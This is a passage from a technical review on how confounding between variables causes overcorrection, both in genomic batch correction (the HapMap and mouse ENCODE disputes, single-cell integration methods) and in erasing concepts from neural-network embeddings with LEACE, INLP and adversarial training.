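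Before correction, the two groups differ by 2.2 on average, more than twice the true effect. After centring, the samples with Y = 1 average 0.32 (a fifth of them are at 0.8 and the rest at 0.2), and those with Y = 0 average −0.32. The difference between the groups is now 0.64. Centring also overcorrects within each group, so that batch 1 is 0.6 lower than batch 0.

In general, centring multiplies the group difference by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between Y and Z. Nygaard and colleagues show that centring subtracts from every sample the average group effect in its batch. In this example, that average is ρ higher in batch 1 than in batch 0. The probability of being in batch 1 is also ρ higher for samples with Y = 1 than for samples with Y = 0. Centring therefore removes a fraction ρ × ρ of the difference between the groups. In the earlier eight-sample example, the correlation was 0.5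 and centring reduced the difference from 2 to 1.5, which is the 75% given by the formula.

| Correlation | Samples where Y and Z agree | Gap between batch means | Part of the gap due to Y | Group difference after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 100% | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The factor does not depend on the size of the batch effect. If the batches in the 80% example had no technical differences, their means would still differ by 0.6 because of Y, and centring would still cut the group difference to 0.64. Correcting "just in case" can therefore increase the error. Without correction, the group difference is wrong by 0.6 times the batch effect, while centring makes it wrong by 0.36. If the batch effect is positive but smaller than 0.6, the uncorrected data are more accurate.

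Not correcting the data can also reverse the sign of the effect. If Y and Z agreed in only 20% of samples, their correlation would be −0.6, and the uncorrected readings would be 0.2 lower for samples with Y = 1 than for the others, even though Y = 1 raises the reading by 1.

Nygaard and colleagues point out that with more than two groups, centring can create false differences between them. Suppose groups A and B both have a value of 4, group C has a value of 0, and there is no batch effect. Batch 1 has equal numbers of A and C samples, so its mean is 2. Batch 2 has three B samples for every C sample, so its mean is 3. After centring, A has a value of 2 and B has a value of 1.

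An analyst who knows Y for every sample can avoid this bias with the two-way model. In the 80% example, the groups differ by 1 within each batch, so the model estimates the effect correctly on average, provided the batch shifts both groups equally. The estimate is less precise than one from a balanced design, however. Nygaard and colleagues give a formula in which a batch with a samples from one group and b from the other contributes ab / (a + b) to the precision of the comparison. If one batch has 40 and 10 samples from the two groups and the other has 10 and 40, each contributes 8, for a total of 16. A balanced design with 100 samples would reach 25. The 100 confounded samples therefore give only as much precision as 64 balanced ones, and an analyst who cleans the data first and then counts all 100 will be overconfident.

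The effective sample size is again multiplied by 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.9, 100 samples are as informative as 19 would be if Y and Z were uncorrelated. The estimate then depends heavily on the roughly five samples in which Y and Z disagree, so mislabelling one of them can change it substantially. At a correlation of 1, the samples provide no information for the estimate.

### The HapMap expression dispute

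The 2007 dispute about gene expression in people of European and Asian ancestry involved nearly complete confounding. Spielman and colleagues had measured 4,197 genes in cell lines from HapMap, a project that catalogued human genetic variation. They estimated that about a quarter of these genes differed in expression between the two groups, using a threshold strict enough to make even one false positive unlikely.

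Such a threshold misses many real differences. In *On the design and analysis of gene expression studies in human populations*, Akey and colleagues instead used the whole distribution of p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the gene does not really differ. By this method, at least 78% of genes differed between the populations. They found that implausible, since their recent comparison of people with European and African ancestry had given about 17%. Because that earlier study was smaller, they repeatedly drew eight people from each of the two HapMap populations to match its size, and an average of 43% of genes still differed.

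They then adjusted for the year in which the laboratory had processed each array, and the estimate fell to 0%. The same readings gave 78% or 0%, depending on whether one attributes the shared difference to ancestry or to the year. Akey and colleagues claimed that nobody could attribute the differences to biology from these data, not that the populations have identical expression. The comparison among Europeans alone, described earlier, supported this claim by showing that processing could produce differences as large as those observed, but it could not show how much of the difference between populations came from processing.

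The original paper stated that the laboratory had randomised the growing and processing of the cell lines by population, but Spielman and Cheung acknowledged in their reply that it had not. The laboratory had grown other European cell lines alongside the Asian ones, but not the European HapMap lines used in the comparison. It had processed all but four of the European HapMap samples in earlier years than any of the Asian ones.

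As evidence from outside the confounded comparison, Spielman and Cheung cited another group's study, which they said confirmed the results. They also reported that, for the genes whose expression seemed to depend most clearly on a nearby genetic variant, differences in how common the variant was largely explained the expression differences between the populations. Akey and colleagues had already objected to this kind of argument. A processing date cannot change a person's genes, but when population and batch coincide, any variant that is more common in one population is also more common in one batch, so its apparent link with expression may be a batch effect too. The genetic argument therefore holds only if the link also appears among samples from a single batch.

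Spielman and Cheung later co-wrote *Effects of cis and trans Genetic Ancestry on Gene Expression* (Price, Patterson and colleagues, 2008), a study better designed for this purpose. It examined African Americans, whose proportion of European ancestry varies from person to person. According to its abstract, quoted by Khan (2008) in *Gene expression, African Americans & Europeans*, working within one population minimizes non-genetic differences. A laboratory also has no reason to process participants separately by their proportion of European ancestry.

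### The mouse ENCODE dispute

The comparison of human and mouse tissues mentioned earlier had the same problem, despite steps to avoid it. Lin and colleagues in the Mouse ENCODE Consortium knew that existing human and mouse data came from different laboratories at different times. For their 2014 paper, they therefore collected new data on 13 tissues from each species, in one laboratory and with one protocol. The samples still grouped mainly by species. This contradicted earlier studies, in which a mouse liver resembled a human liver more than it resembled other mouse organs, and it raised doubts about the mouse as a model for medicine.

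Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, used the raw sequencing files to work out which samples had been sequenced together. Each entry in these files begins with a line that identifies the machine, the run and the lane (a channel on the slide that the machine reads). These lines showed that the samples had been sequenced in five batches on four machines. Only one batch contained both human and mouse samples. The other four formed two pairs, each with a human batch and a mouse batch of nearly the same tissues.

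Gilad and Mizrahi-Man first reproduced the grouping by species. They then ran ComBat with batch, species and tissue in the model, and the 26 samples grouped largely by tissue. They examined the principal components, which are the patterns that account for the most variation in the data. None of the first five, which together accounted for 56% of the variation, separated the species, but the sixth, which accounted for 6%, did. Other analysis choices, such as the unit of expression, made little difference.

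Each batch contained several tissues, so the correction preserved differences between tissues within a batch. But it removed most of the differences between the human batches and the mouse batches, whatever their cause. Including species in the model could do little to protect the species effect, because only one batch allowed a direct comparison of the two species. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man acknowledged that they had removed most of the species effect along with the batch effect. They called the consortium's conclusion "unwarranted, not wrong", because the study design could not settle the question.

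In the open reviews published with Gilad and Mizrahi-Man's article, Rafael Irizarry saw no reason to apply ComBat, because a model that removes species will produce data that no longer group by species. Michael Eisen, another reviewer, regarded the corrected plots as an illustration of the flaw and not quite as a result. Gilad agreed with Irizarry that correction was futile with this design, and argued that it was up to the consortium to rule out the technical explanation.

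Irizarry also proposed using the existing data to find a lower bound on how large batch effects can be. An analyst could compare the two mouse batches with each other, and then the two human batches, so that species is constant in each comparison. Gilad considered this beyond the scope of the reanalysis. The bound might also have been loose, because the two human batches came from neighbouring lanes of one run and may have differed less than batches on separate machines.

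The original team stood by their finding. Vence reported in *Week in Review* that Michael Snyder, a member of the team, was not convinced that the reanalysis affected the finding. Lin replied in the article's comments with new data. The team had resequenced the samples with a new lane assignment, and the species still differed visibly, according to *mouse human transcriptomics and batch effects*, a June 2015 blog post. The post's author also thought that the tissues of the two species would line up if one ignored the main pattern separating the species.

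The second run made it much less likely that lanes and machines explained the grouping, but it reused the same samples. Mick Watson, another reviewer of Gilad and Mizrahi-Man's article, found signs that the laboratory had extracted or prepared the human and mouse samples differently, such as far more ribosomal RNA in the human samples, which the preparation should have removed. Lior Pachter, a fourth reviewer, noted that apart from ovaries and testes, the tissues of one species came from males and those of the other from females. Species was therefore still confounded with sex and probably with preparation, and reassigning the samples to lanes could not change that. Researchers later pooled four data sets, including this one, and found that samples grouped strongly by tissue across species.

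### Confounding in text

The same arithmetic applies to concept erasure, although this is an inference from the formulas. Oracle LEACE is equivalent to centring, so it also multiplies the task difference by 1 − ρ² in any embedding dimension to which the concept and the task each add a fixed amount.

Text that researchers collect rather than design is almost never balanced. In a collection of biographies, for example, gender correlates with profession. Suppose a collection has 400 biographies of female nurses, 100 of male nurses, 100 of female surgeons and 400 of male surgeons. The correlation between gender and profession then has a magnitude of 0.6. In each dimension that depends on profession but not directly on gender, removing the whole difference between the averages for men and women would also remove 36% of the difference between nurses and surgeons.

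Researchers can repair this imbalance more easily than a laboratory can repair a confounded experiment. The simplest remedy is to keep 100 biographies of each kind and estimate the gender difference from those 400. This wastes data, because a two-way model fitted to all 1,000 would estimate the difference as precisely as 640 balanced biographies would. Weighting each biography from the two large groups by a quarter also balances the averages without discarding any text.

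Another option is to write the missing texts. A researcher can copy each biography, change the name and pronouns, and run both versions through the network. The resulting 2,000 texts are balanced. Profession is the same within each pair, so subtracting one embedding from the other cancels it. The closest genomic equivalent is to divide a tissue sample and process one half in each batch, but this is harder because it requires enough tissue and a second round of laboratory work. Rewriting can remove even complete confounding, since a researcher could produce biographies of male nurses for a collection that had none.

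Rewriting text can leave some confounding in place, as the second mouse ENCODE run did. Changing "she" to "he" changes only the explicit markers of gender. If the women's biographies in the collection also mentioned teaching more often, both versions of a biography would mention it equally, so an eraser fitted to the pairs would ignore it. A probe could then still use mentions of teaching to predict gender in the original biographies. It could also use profession, because balancing the texts used to fit the eraser does not balance the texts it is later applied to.

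Balancing gender against profession also leaves other correlations untouched, such as between gender and biography length. Laboratories can assign samples to batches at random, which tends to balance even variables that nobody recorded. Akey and colleagues recommended balancing or randomising studies. Researchers cannot randomly assign a gender to the people in existing biographies, but they can choose the gender at random for each prompt they write from a template.

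## Overcorrection in genomic data

Overcorrection is the removal of wanted signal along with the unwanted variable. It has three main causes, none of which requires a mistake in the batch labels:

- *Confounded design.* Batch and biology vary together, as in the earlier example where centring removed 36% of the group difference.
- *Too many dimensions removed.* The correction deletes more variation than the batch effect accounts for. This can happen even in a balanced design.
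- *Forced overlap.* The correction makes batches look alike although they contain different populations, so cells of one type end up among cells of another.

How much a correction removes also depends on what the analyst treats as a batch. Suppose 20 donors give one sample each, and two laboratories process ten samples each. The 20 sample averages can differ along 19 independent dimensions. Equalising the two laboratories' averages removes one of those dimensions, while equalising the sample averages removes all 19, including any average difference between healthy and ill donors. According to Li and colleagues, single-cell studies usually treat each sample as a batch, and some correct for overlapping variables at once, such as the data set, the technology and the sample, which increases the risk of overcorrection.

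### How integration methods align batches

Researchers combine single-cell measurements from many donors and laboratories into atlases of an organ or a whole body, a step they call integration. The batches rarely contain the same mix of cells, so centring each batch would remove part of the difference between cell types. Integration methods make more flexible corrections, but any of them can still merge distinct cell types.

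Some methods, including fastMNN, Scanorama and the software package Seurat, look for matching cells in different batches. The basic version uses mutual nearest neighbours:

1. For each cell in batch 1, find the most similar cells in batch 2, and do the same in the other direction.
2. Keep the pairs in which each cell is among the other's nearest neighbours.
3. Treat the difference between the two cells in a pair as an estimate of the batch effect, and average the estimates from nearby pairs to get a correction for each cell.
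4. Subtract the correction.

The second step partly protects a cell type that is missing from one batch. Suppose both batches contain CD4 T cells, but only batch 1 contains CD8 T cells, a similar kind of white blood cell. A CD8 cell's nearest neighbour in batch 2 is a CD4 cell. That CD4 cell usually has closer neighbours among the CD4 cells of batch 1, so no pair forms. The protection fails if the batch effect shifts the CD4 cells of batch 2 towards the CD8 cells of batch 1. McCarter (2026), in *Confounder-Aware Feature Correction for Single-Cell Batch Integration*, objects that analysts cannot tell from the data whether a pair joins two cells in the same state or a cell and its nearest available substitute.

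Harmony, another popular method, alternates between clustering and correction:

1. Summarise each cell by its principal components.
2. Group the cells into clusters, letting a cell belong partly to several, and penalise clusters that one batch dominates.
3. Within each cluster, shift the batches towards a common centre.
4. Repeat until the clusters stop changing.

Harmony can therefore correct different cell types by different amounts. But the penalty in step 2 also discourages a cluster for a cell type that only one batch contains, which can push those cells into a cluster with other cell types.

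A third approach uses an autoencoder, a network in which an encoder compresses each cell's expression into an embedding and a decoder reconstructs the expression from it. In a conditional autoencoder such as scVI, the decoder also receives the batch label, so the embedding does not need to carry it. Training minimises:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × KL

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the embeddings depart from a standard normal distribution. It penalizes storing information in the embeddings, so the encoder tends to drop information the decoder already has. But if a cell type occurs in only one batch, the decoder can also use the batch label to reconstruct some of that type's distinguishing features, and the embedding may lose them.

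Adversarial methods add a classifier that tries to predict the batch from the embedding. The classifier learns to reduce its own prediction error, while the encoder learns to increase it:

encoder's loss = autoencoder loss − κ × classifier's error

The weight κ sets the strength of the correction. If the correction is complete, the embeddings have the same distribution in every batch, which can give cells of different types the same embedding. Suppose two batches have 1,000 cells each. The first has 500 immune cells and 500 pancreatic cells, and the second has 100 immune cells and 900 pancreatic cells. If the distributions are identical, we can pair each cell in the first batch with a different cell in the second that has the same embedding. Only 100 of the first batch's immune cells can be paired with immune cells, so at least 400 must share embeddings with pancreatic cells.

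### Missing and rare cell types

Luecken, Büttner and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics*, compared 16 methods on 13 tasks. Five tasks used expression data, two used simulations, and six used measurements of which parts of the genome are accessible. Including different ways of preparing the data, they attempted 590 runs. They scored how well each run removed batch effects and conserved biology, and found a trade-off between the two, especially in complex tasks. Scaling the genes to a common spread, a routine preparatory step, improved batch removal in 79% of comparisons but reduced the conservation of biology in 72%.

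The losses were easiest to see where batch and biology overlapped. In the lung task, the data came from the airways and the tissue where gas exchange takes place, and the cells that line blood vessels have different functions in each. Seurat and BBKNN, which links each cell to neighbours in every batch, merged these cells across locations, while Scanorama kept them apart. In a task with human immune cells, four cell types occurred in only one study. Harmony kept the cells of each type together but placed the four types on top of one another.

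Real tissues differ in many ways, so these cases do not isolate the effect of imbalance. Maan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The differential impacts of dataset imbalance in single-cell data integration*, started with balanced data and changed one thing at a time. They took blood cells from two healthy donors, processed at different centres, and kept 400 cells of each of six types in each batch. They then either cut one cell type in one batch to 10% of its size or removed it. They repeated each kind of change 400 times, ran 800 unchanged controls, and tested five integration methods, including Harmony, Scanorama, scVI and Seurat.

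After integration, a nearest-neighbour classifier became worse at recognising most of the reduced cell types, and only B cells were unaffected. Maan and colleagues suspected this was because B cells resemble none of the other five types (two kinds of monocyte, two kinds of T cell, and natural killer cells). When they merged similar types, leaving B cells, monocytes, and a combined group of T and natural killer cells, imbalance did much less harm. Part of the loss may have come from having fewer cells, since cutting a type to 10% in one batch leaves only 440 of its 800 cells. But B cells lost just as many, so similarity to another type must matter too.

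The imbalance also changed the rankings of marker genes, which researchers use to identify cell types. Many moved by as many as ten places, enough to change how an analyst would label a cluster from its top ten genes. Rankings for natural killer cells changed even when the team had reduced the number of cells of a different type. The published version, *Characterizing the impacts of dataset imbalance on single-cell data integration* (2024), extended the work to 2,600 integration experiments.

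However, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, cites a comparison in which scVI and Harmony performed well even under strong imbalance. But an overall score can stay high when one cell type is lost. In the experiments by Maan and colleagues, overall clustering scores correlated only weakly with how well the classifier recognised the reduced cell type.

*A comprehensive benchmarking study on computational tools for cross-omics label transfer* (2026) compares 27 tools for a related task, copying cell-type labels from expression data to genome-accessibility data. Its results also suggest that cell-type imbalance is a problem. After the researchers removed cell types found in only one kind of data, 18 of the tools improved on at least one measure of accuracy. But the researchers also removed these types from the evaluation, which may have made the test easier.

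Comparing methods in advance does not guarantee that rare cell types will remain distinguishable. *An integrated cell atlas of the lung in health and disease* tested ten methods on 372,111 cells from 72 donors, but the rare immune cells mentioned earlier still became indistinguishable in the finished atlas. Li and colleagues identify them as megakaryocytes, which produce platelets, and regulatory T cells, which restrain immune responses.

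### What happens when analysts strengthen the correction

Correction methods that work well for similar samples often leave large differences between species or technologies, so analysts may strengthen the correction. *Integrating single-cell RNA-seq datasets with substantial batch effects* (Hrovatin, Moinfar and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger correction on five pairs of data sets. One pair combined about 263,000 mouse pancreas cells with 192,000 human pancreas cells.

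In a conditional autoencoder, raising the KL weight λ mixed the batches better but preserved cell types less well. Some dimensions of the embedding had shrunk almost to zero in every cell, and rescaling all dimensions to the same spread removed both effects. The apparent improvement had therefore come from using fewer dimensions. The KL term does not distinguish technical from biological variation, so it compresses both.

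Adversarial training caused a different kind of damage. The team added a batch classifier to the same autoencoder. As they gradually increased the classifier's weight κ, acinar cells, which make digestive enzymes, began to mix with immune cells, and at the highest settings insulin-producing beta cells did too. Without the classifier, the autoencoder had kept these types apart. GLUE, an established adversarial method, made similar mistakes, such as mixing mature fat cells with their precursors in fat tissue. To prevent this, GLUE gives less weight to populations that are unbalanced between batches, but it has to identify them from a preliminary integration, which can itself be wrong.

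An experiment with skin data links GLUE's failures to imbalance. The mouse and human data both included healthy and diseased cells, and GLUE was the best of the tested methods at matching diseased human cells with diseased mouse cells. When the researchers removed the diseased human samples, GLUE mixed diseased mouse cells with healthy human cells much more than before, and no GLUE setting prevented a large shift.

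Hrovatin and colleagues propose replacing the adversarial classifier with a cycle-consistency loss. The network encodes a cell, decodes it as if it came from the other batch, and encodes the result. The loss penalises any difference between the two embeddings. It compares each cell only with a reconstructed version of itself, so the batches do not need to have the same distribution. Their method, sysVI, combines this loss with a more flexible alternative to the normal distribution. It mixed batches less thoroughly than GLUE but preserved more variation within cell types. Imbalance still affected it, since removing the diseased human samples also made its results worse, though by less.

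Adversarial correction can also blur differences that are partly biological when the batch is a person or a tissue. Andrade, Nguyen and Montillo (2024), in *scMEDAL for the interpretable analysis of single-cell transcriptomics data*, applied adversarial correction to brain cells from 31 people with and without autism. One type of neuron, which earlier work had found to be dysregulated in autism, formed a distinct cluster in an ordinary autoencoder but dispersed after adversarial training. In heart data, muscle cells from the upper and lower chambers merged. These results come from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances. Andrade and colleagues take the dispersal as a sign that donor effects were successfully removed, but each donor either had autism or did not, so removing all donor differences would also remove the average effect of autism. Their method trains a second network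 to preserve the batch-specific variation, so researchers can still study it.

If forced overlap causes much of the damage, matching batches only within each cell type should help. McCarter's method, ConDo, does this. It learns one transformation per batch that brings cells of the same type into line, then applies it to every cell in the batch. One version shifts and rescales each gene separately, as ComBat does, while the other (affine) can also mix genes. McCarter compared them with ComBat on six atlases of 39,000 to 483,000 cells, using a score that gives 60% of the weight to biology and 40% to batch removal:

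| Atlas | ComBat | ConDo, shift and scale | ConDo, affine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human kidney | 0.764 | 0.805 | 0.815 |
| Human, several tissues (GTEx) | 0.705 | 0.555 | 0.646 |
| Mouse hypothalamus | 0.613 | 0.679 | 0.715 |
| Human immune cells | 0.734 | 0.807 | 0.794 |
| Mouse pancreas | 0.720 | 0.781 | 0.670 |
| Human, several organs (Tabula Sapiens) | 0.673 | 0.516 | 0.702 |

Each version of ConDo beat ComBat on four of the six atlases. Choosing the better version for each atlas raises this to five, but that choice uses the test scores. ConDo also had access to the cell-type labels that the score uses to measure biology, and ComBat did not. The results give some support to matching within cell types, but the shift-and-scale version did much worse than ComBat on both atlases that span several organs.

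### The cost of correcting too little

Weak correction also causes problems, including the misdirected chemotherapy described earlier. In the pancreas data, scVI preserved biology well but left the beta cells of mice and humans far apart. A researcher could mistake that gap for a fundamental difference between the species. In the skin data, scVI and Harmony mixed diseased human cells almost equally with healthy and diseased mouse cells, and so missed a real similarity between the diseases. Bioconductor's *Correction diagnostics*, a guide for analysts, notes that a cluster found mainly in one batch may reflect either incomplete correction or a genuine population, and that telling them apart requires knowledge of the biology.

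How much loss is acceptable depends on the use. Someone labeling the main cell types in a new sample benefits from strong alignment with a reference atlas, while someone comparing an animal model with human disease needs to keep the differences between them. Luecken and colleagues recommend BBKNN or Seurat for a broad overview of data with strong batch effects, and Scanorama for finding rare cells. A shared atlas can reasonably lose some detail if its users can return to the original data when they study a rare type.

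Researchers can also avoid integration. Luecken and colleagues suggest agreeing on cell-type names across data sets, then analysing the raw data with a statistical model that includes batch as a variable. For systems with little in common, such as early lab-grown tissue and adult organs, Hrovatin and colleagues suggest analysing each separately and comparing the results.

### Implications for adversarial erasure in neural networks

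Adversarial training can also erase a concept from a neural network. For example, a classifier is trained to predict gender from the embedding of a biography, while the encoder is trained to make the classifier fail. McCarter partly connects batch correction to concept erasure by treating batch integration as a form of domain adaptation, which makes data from different sources comparable. The single-cell studies did not test concept erasure, so the rest of the argument is an inference from the shared training objective.

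In the earlier collection of biographies, 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and the rest are surgeons. If adversarial training succeeds completely, the embeddings of women and men have the same distribution, so any classifier that uses only the embeddings must label the same share of each group as nurses. If that share is 80%, the classifier can label every woman correctly but must mislabel at least 60% of the men. With equal numbers of women and men, changing the share can move errors from one group to the other but cannot reduce the total. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed 70%, even if the original embeddings identified every profession perfectly.

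Centring, mean projection and LEACE do not impose this limit, because they equalise only the averages. In the earlier numerical example with the same correlation, centring left one group's average readings above zero and the other's below, so without noise a threshold at zero would still separate the groups perfectly. Successful adversarial erasure offers more protection because it also defeats nonlinear probes, but it must destroy more task information when the concept correlates with the task.

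The loss is greatest when combinations are missing from the data. If the collection had no male nurses, the encoder could hide the gender of the female nurses only by placing them among surgeons. In a balanced collection, the distributions for men and women can match without mixing professions, which is consistent with GLUE's good results on the balanced skin data. Researchers could run the equivalent of the skin experiment on text by training an adversarial eraser on balanced biographies, removing the male nurses, training it again, and measuring how much harder it becomes to tell female nurses from surgeons.

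## Damage to other information when a concept is erased from a network

Mean projection and LEACE avoid the accuracy limit of adversarial training, but they can still reduce performance on the task. When the concept correlates with the task, the direction they delete also contains some of the information used for the task.

### The tilted concept direction

Take the earlier example in which each input has two numbers:

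x1 = 2Z + noise

x2 = Y + noise

The noise terms are as before, but Z and Y, which were independent, now agree in 80% of inputs, so their correlation is 0.6. The concept still affects only x1, so the true concept axis is horizontal. A linear eraser, however, estimates the concept's direction from the covariance between the embedding and Z. A label that is 0 or 1 half the time has a variance of 0.25, so:

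Cov(x1, Z) = 2 × 0.25 = 0.5

Cov(x2, Z) = Cov(Y, Z) = 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15

The estimated direction is (0.5, 0.15), about 17 degrees off the true axis. The class means are (0, 0.2) for Z = 0 and (2, 0.8) for Z = 1, and their difference, (2, 0.6), is four times the estimated vector, so it has the same direction. The 0.6 is the amount Y added to the gap between batch means in the earlier example of partial confounding.

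More data would not remove the tilt, because linear guardedness requires it. If an eraser deleted only the horizontal axis, x2 would remain, and x2 averages 0.8 when Z = 1 but 0.2 when Z = 0. A linear probe could still predict the concept through the task. Any eraser that deletes just the tilted direction keeps a single quantity:

s = x2 − 0.3 × x1

Mean projection and LEACE both keep s, and differ only in where they place it in the edited embedding. The difference between the two task groups shrinks from 1 in x2 to 0.64 in s, the same loss as from centring. The subtraction also brings some of x1's noise into s. How much depends on how strongly the embedding encodes the concept:

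| Effect of Z on x1 | Estimated direction | Angle from the true axis | Noise variance in s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.5, 0.15) | 17° | 1.09 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.15) | 31° | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | (0.125, 0.15) | 50° | 2.44 |
| 0 | (0, 0.15) | 90° | no task signal left |

The last row is the worst case, in which the embedding doesn't encode the concept at all. The estimated direction is then the task axis, so erasing it removes the task information. Centring batches that have no technical differences does similar harm.

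An eraser fitted to a balanced sample would erase only the horizontal axis, because Cov(Y, Z) would be zero. It would leave x2 intact, so the concept could still be inferred indirectly from the task information there. This is acceptable if the aim is to remove the association only among inputs with the same task label, but not if the aim is to remove it overall.

Pont and Garth measure this kind of damage directly. They score each concept by how much a fitted probe improves on the best constant guess, and define the interference of Z with Y as:

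interference = 1 − (score of Y after erasing Z) / (score of Y before)

Measured by squared error, the interference in the 80% example is 0.74. Part of that loss is intended, because before erasure a probe could use x1 to guess Y through Z. But the score still falls by 59% compared with a probe that used only x2. Across Pont and Garth's data sets and erasers, separating the concepts before erasure raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy by an average of 21.89 points, and about as much of the erased concept remained detectable as without separation.

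### Why a probe can use task features

INLP takes its directions from trained probes, which can tilt for a different reason. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, analysed a setting that should make a probe's job easy. They assumed that:

1. Some dimensions of the embedding hold only concept features, and the others hold only task features.
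2. The concept features alone allow a linear probe to predict the concept perfectly.
3. Among the points closest to the boundary of a "clean" probe, which uses only concept features, the task features also separate the concept's classes.

It has been proved that a probe trained for the widest possible margin will still give some weight to the task features. The points closest to the boundary determine the margin, and a small weight on the task features moves those points further away without bringing any other point as close as they were.

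Four invented biographies show the effect:

| Biography | Task feature | Concept feature | Distance from clean boundary | Distance from tilted boundary | After one projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | (0, 0) |
| Male surgeon | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.4 | (0, 0) |
| Female surgeon | −1 | 3 | 3 | 1.4 | (−2, 2) |
| Male nurse | 1 | −3 | 3 | 1.4 | (2, −2) |

The sign of the concept feature always identifies gender. But a probe that adds the two features has a wider margin, 1.4 instead of 1, so max-margin training chooses a direction 45 degrees off the concept axis. When INLP deletes that direction, the task feature becomes half the difference between the two original features. The female and male nurses had the same task value before, but now hers is 0 and his is 2, so a profession classifier that ignored gender would now depend on it. Kumar and colleagues call this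 mixing. The next round's probe would delete the only remaining dimension, leaving four identical points.

They proved that each projection shrinks the embeddings as long as the new probe finds a direction that the earlier ones did not cover, so enough rounds can destroy all the information in them.

The four biographies are balanced, so the class means differ by exactly (0, 4), and mean projection would delete the true concept axis. Balancing the data removes the tilt in the covariance, but a max-margin probe may still be tilted because it depends only on the points near the boundary.

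The first two assumptions favour the probe, so the proof depends mainly on the third. Kumar and colleagues show that the conditions are necessary and sufficient when the concept has a single feature. The result also requires max-margin training. Ordinary logistic training on separable data approaches the same solution if it continues indefinitely, but a regularised or early-stopped probe may not. Total collapse also takes many rounds, and a careful user would stop once probes could no longer find the concept.

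Kumar and colleagues therefore ran experiments that did not impose these assumptions. They trained each task classifier only on texts with one value of the concept, so that it could not learn to use the concept. They then removed the concept with INLP while keeping the classifier fixed. An eraser that removed only the concept should not have changed the classifier's accuracy. In one task, the classifier had to detect whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Accuracy fell to the level of random guessing at every correlation they tested except zero. In two tasks with tweets, where the concept was the author's gender or race, accuracy fell below 60%. In an artificial task, it eventually fell to 50% even without correlation, but it fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

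Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In the artificial task, the researchers could directly change the concept, sentence length. When the labels agreed in 80% of texts, the classifier's accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. By then, changing the length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP.

This test is harsh because the classifier stays fixed, and a refitted classifier might recover task information that the projections had moved elsewhere. It is still a fair test of whether a researcher can attribute a drop in a fixed network's performance to the concept.

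Kumar and colleagues also found that adversarial removal reduced the classifier's dependence on negation words in the contradiction task but didn't eliminate it. In the other three tasks, it didn't significantly reduce dependence on the concept. Probe accuracy was a poor measure of whether removal had worked. If the task and concept labels agree in 80% of texts, a probe can predict the concept 80% of the time from task features alone, so we can't tell from that accuracy whether the concept's own features are gone.

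They conjectured that any method based on probing classifiers would fail in similar ways. Mean projection and LEACE, which appeared at about the same time or later, don't train a probe, so they avoid the max-margin tilt and the endless rounds, but they still have the covariance tilt.

### Erasing parts of speech

Elazar and colleagues used INLP for amnesic probing, which tests whether a model relies on a concept. Kumar and colleagues found that INLP also harmed classifiers that did not use the concept, so their results cast doubt on the test's conclusions.

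Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the procedure with better erasers in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They erased three grammatical properties from BERT: a word's syntactic role (41 classes), its fine-grained part of speech (45) and its broad part of speech (12). Before deletion, the model predicted 94.1% of words correctly. The table gives its accuracy after each deletion, followed in brackets by its accuracy after deleting the same number of random directions.

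| Eraser | Syntactic role | Fine part of speech | Broad part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

For two of the three properties, random deletion did more harm than INLP, probably because INLP used so many projections. It needed 779 for syntactic role and 765 for fine part of speech, while BERT's embeddings have only 768 dimensions. Deleting that many random directions leaves almost nothing, so a targeted deletion could hardly do more harm. The other two methods removed at most 45 directions, and their targeted deletions did more harm than random ones in every case.

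The choice of eraser can also change where in the network a property seems to matter. The *LEACE* experiment mentioned earlier erased part of speech from BERT one layer at a time, and INLP removed far more dimensions than LEACE did. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, whereas with LEACE accuracy barely changed until layer 8 and dropped most at layer 11. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the model uses part of speech mainly in layer 11, and that INLP's effect is hard to attribute to the concept because the method removes so much else.

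They then applied concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer in turn, to two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia. They compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal (SAL), an eraser that does not adjust for correlations between dimensions. As a control, they deleted random subspaces with the same number of dimensions, drawing a new one for each batch of text. The table gives the models' prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column is the loss from predicting each word using only its frequency.

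| Model | No erasure | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Word frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
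| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Deleting random subspaces barely changed the loss, so the number of dimensions removed does not by itself explain the increases. The size of the increase depends heavily on the erasure method. In LLaMA 7B, SAL increased the loss by 2.55 bits and LEACE by 1.04. Belrose and colleagues conclude that an experiment with SAL alone would have overstated the model's reliance on part of speech.

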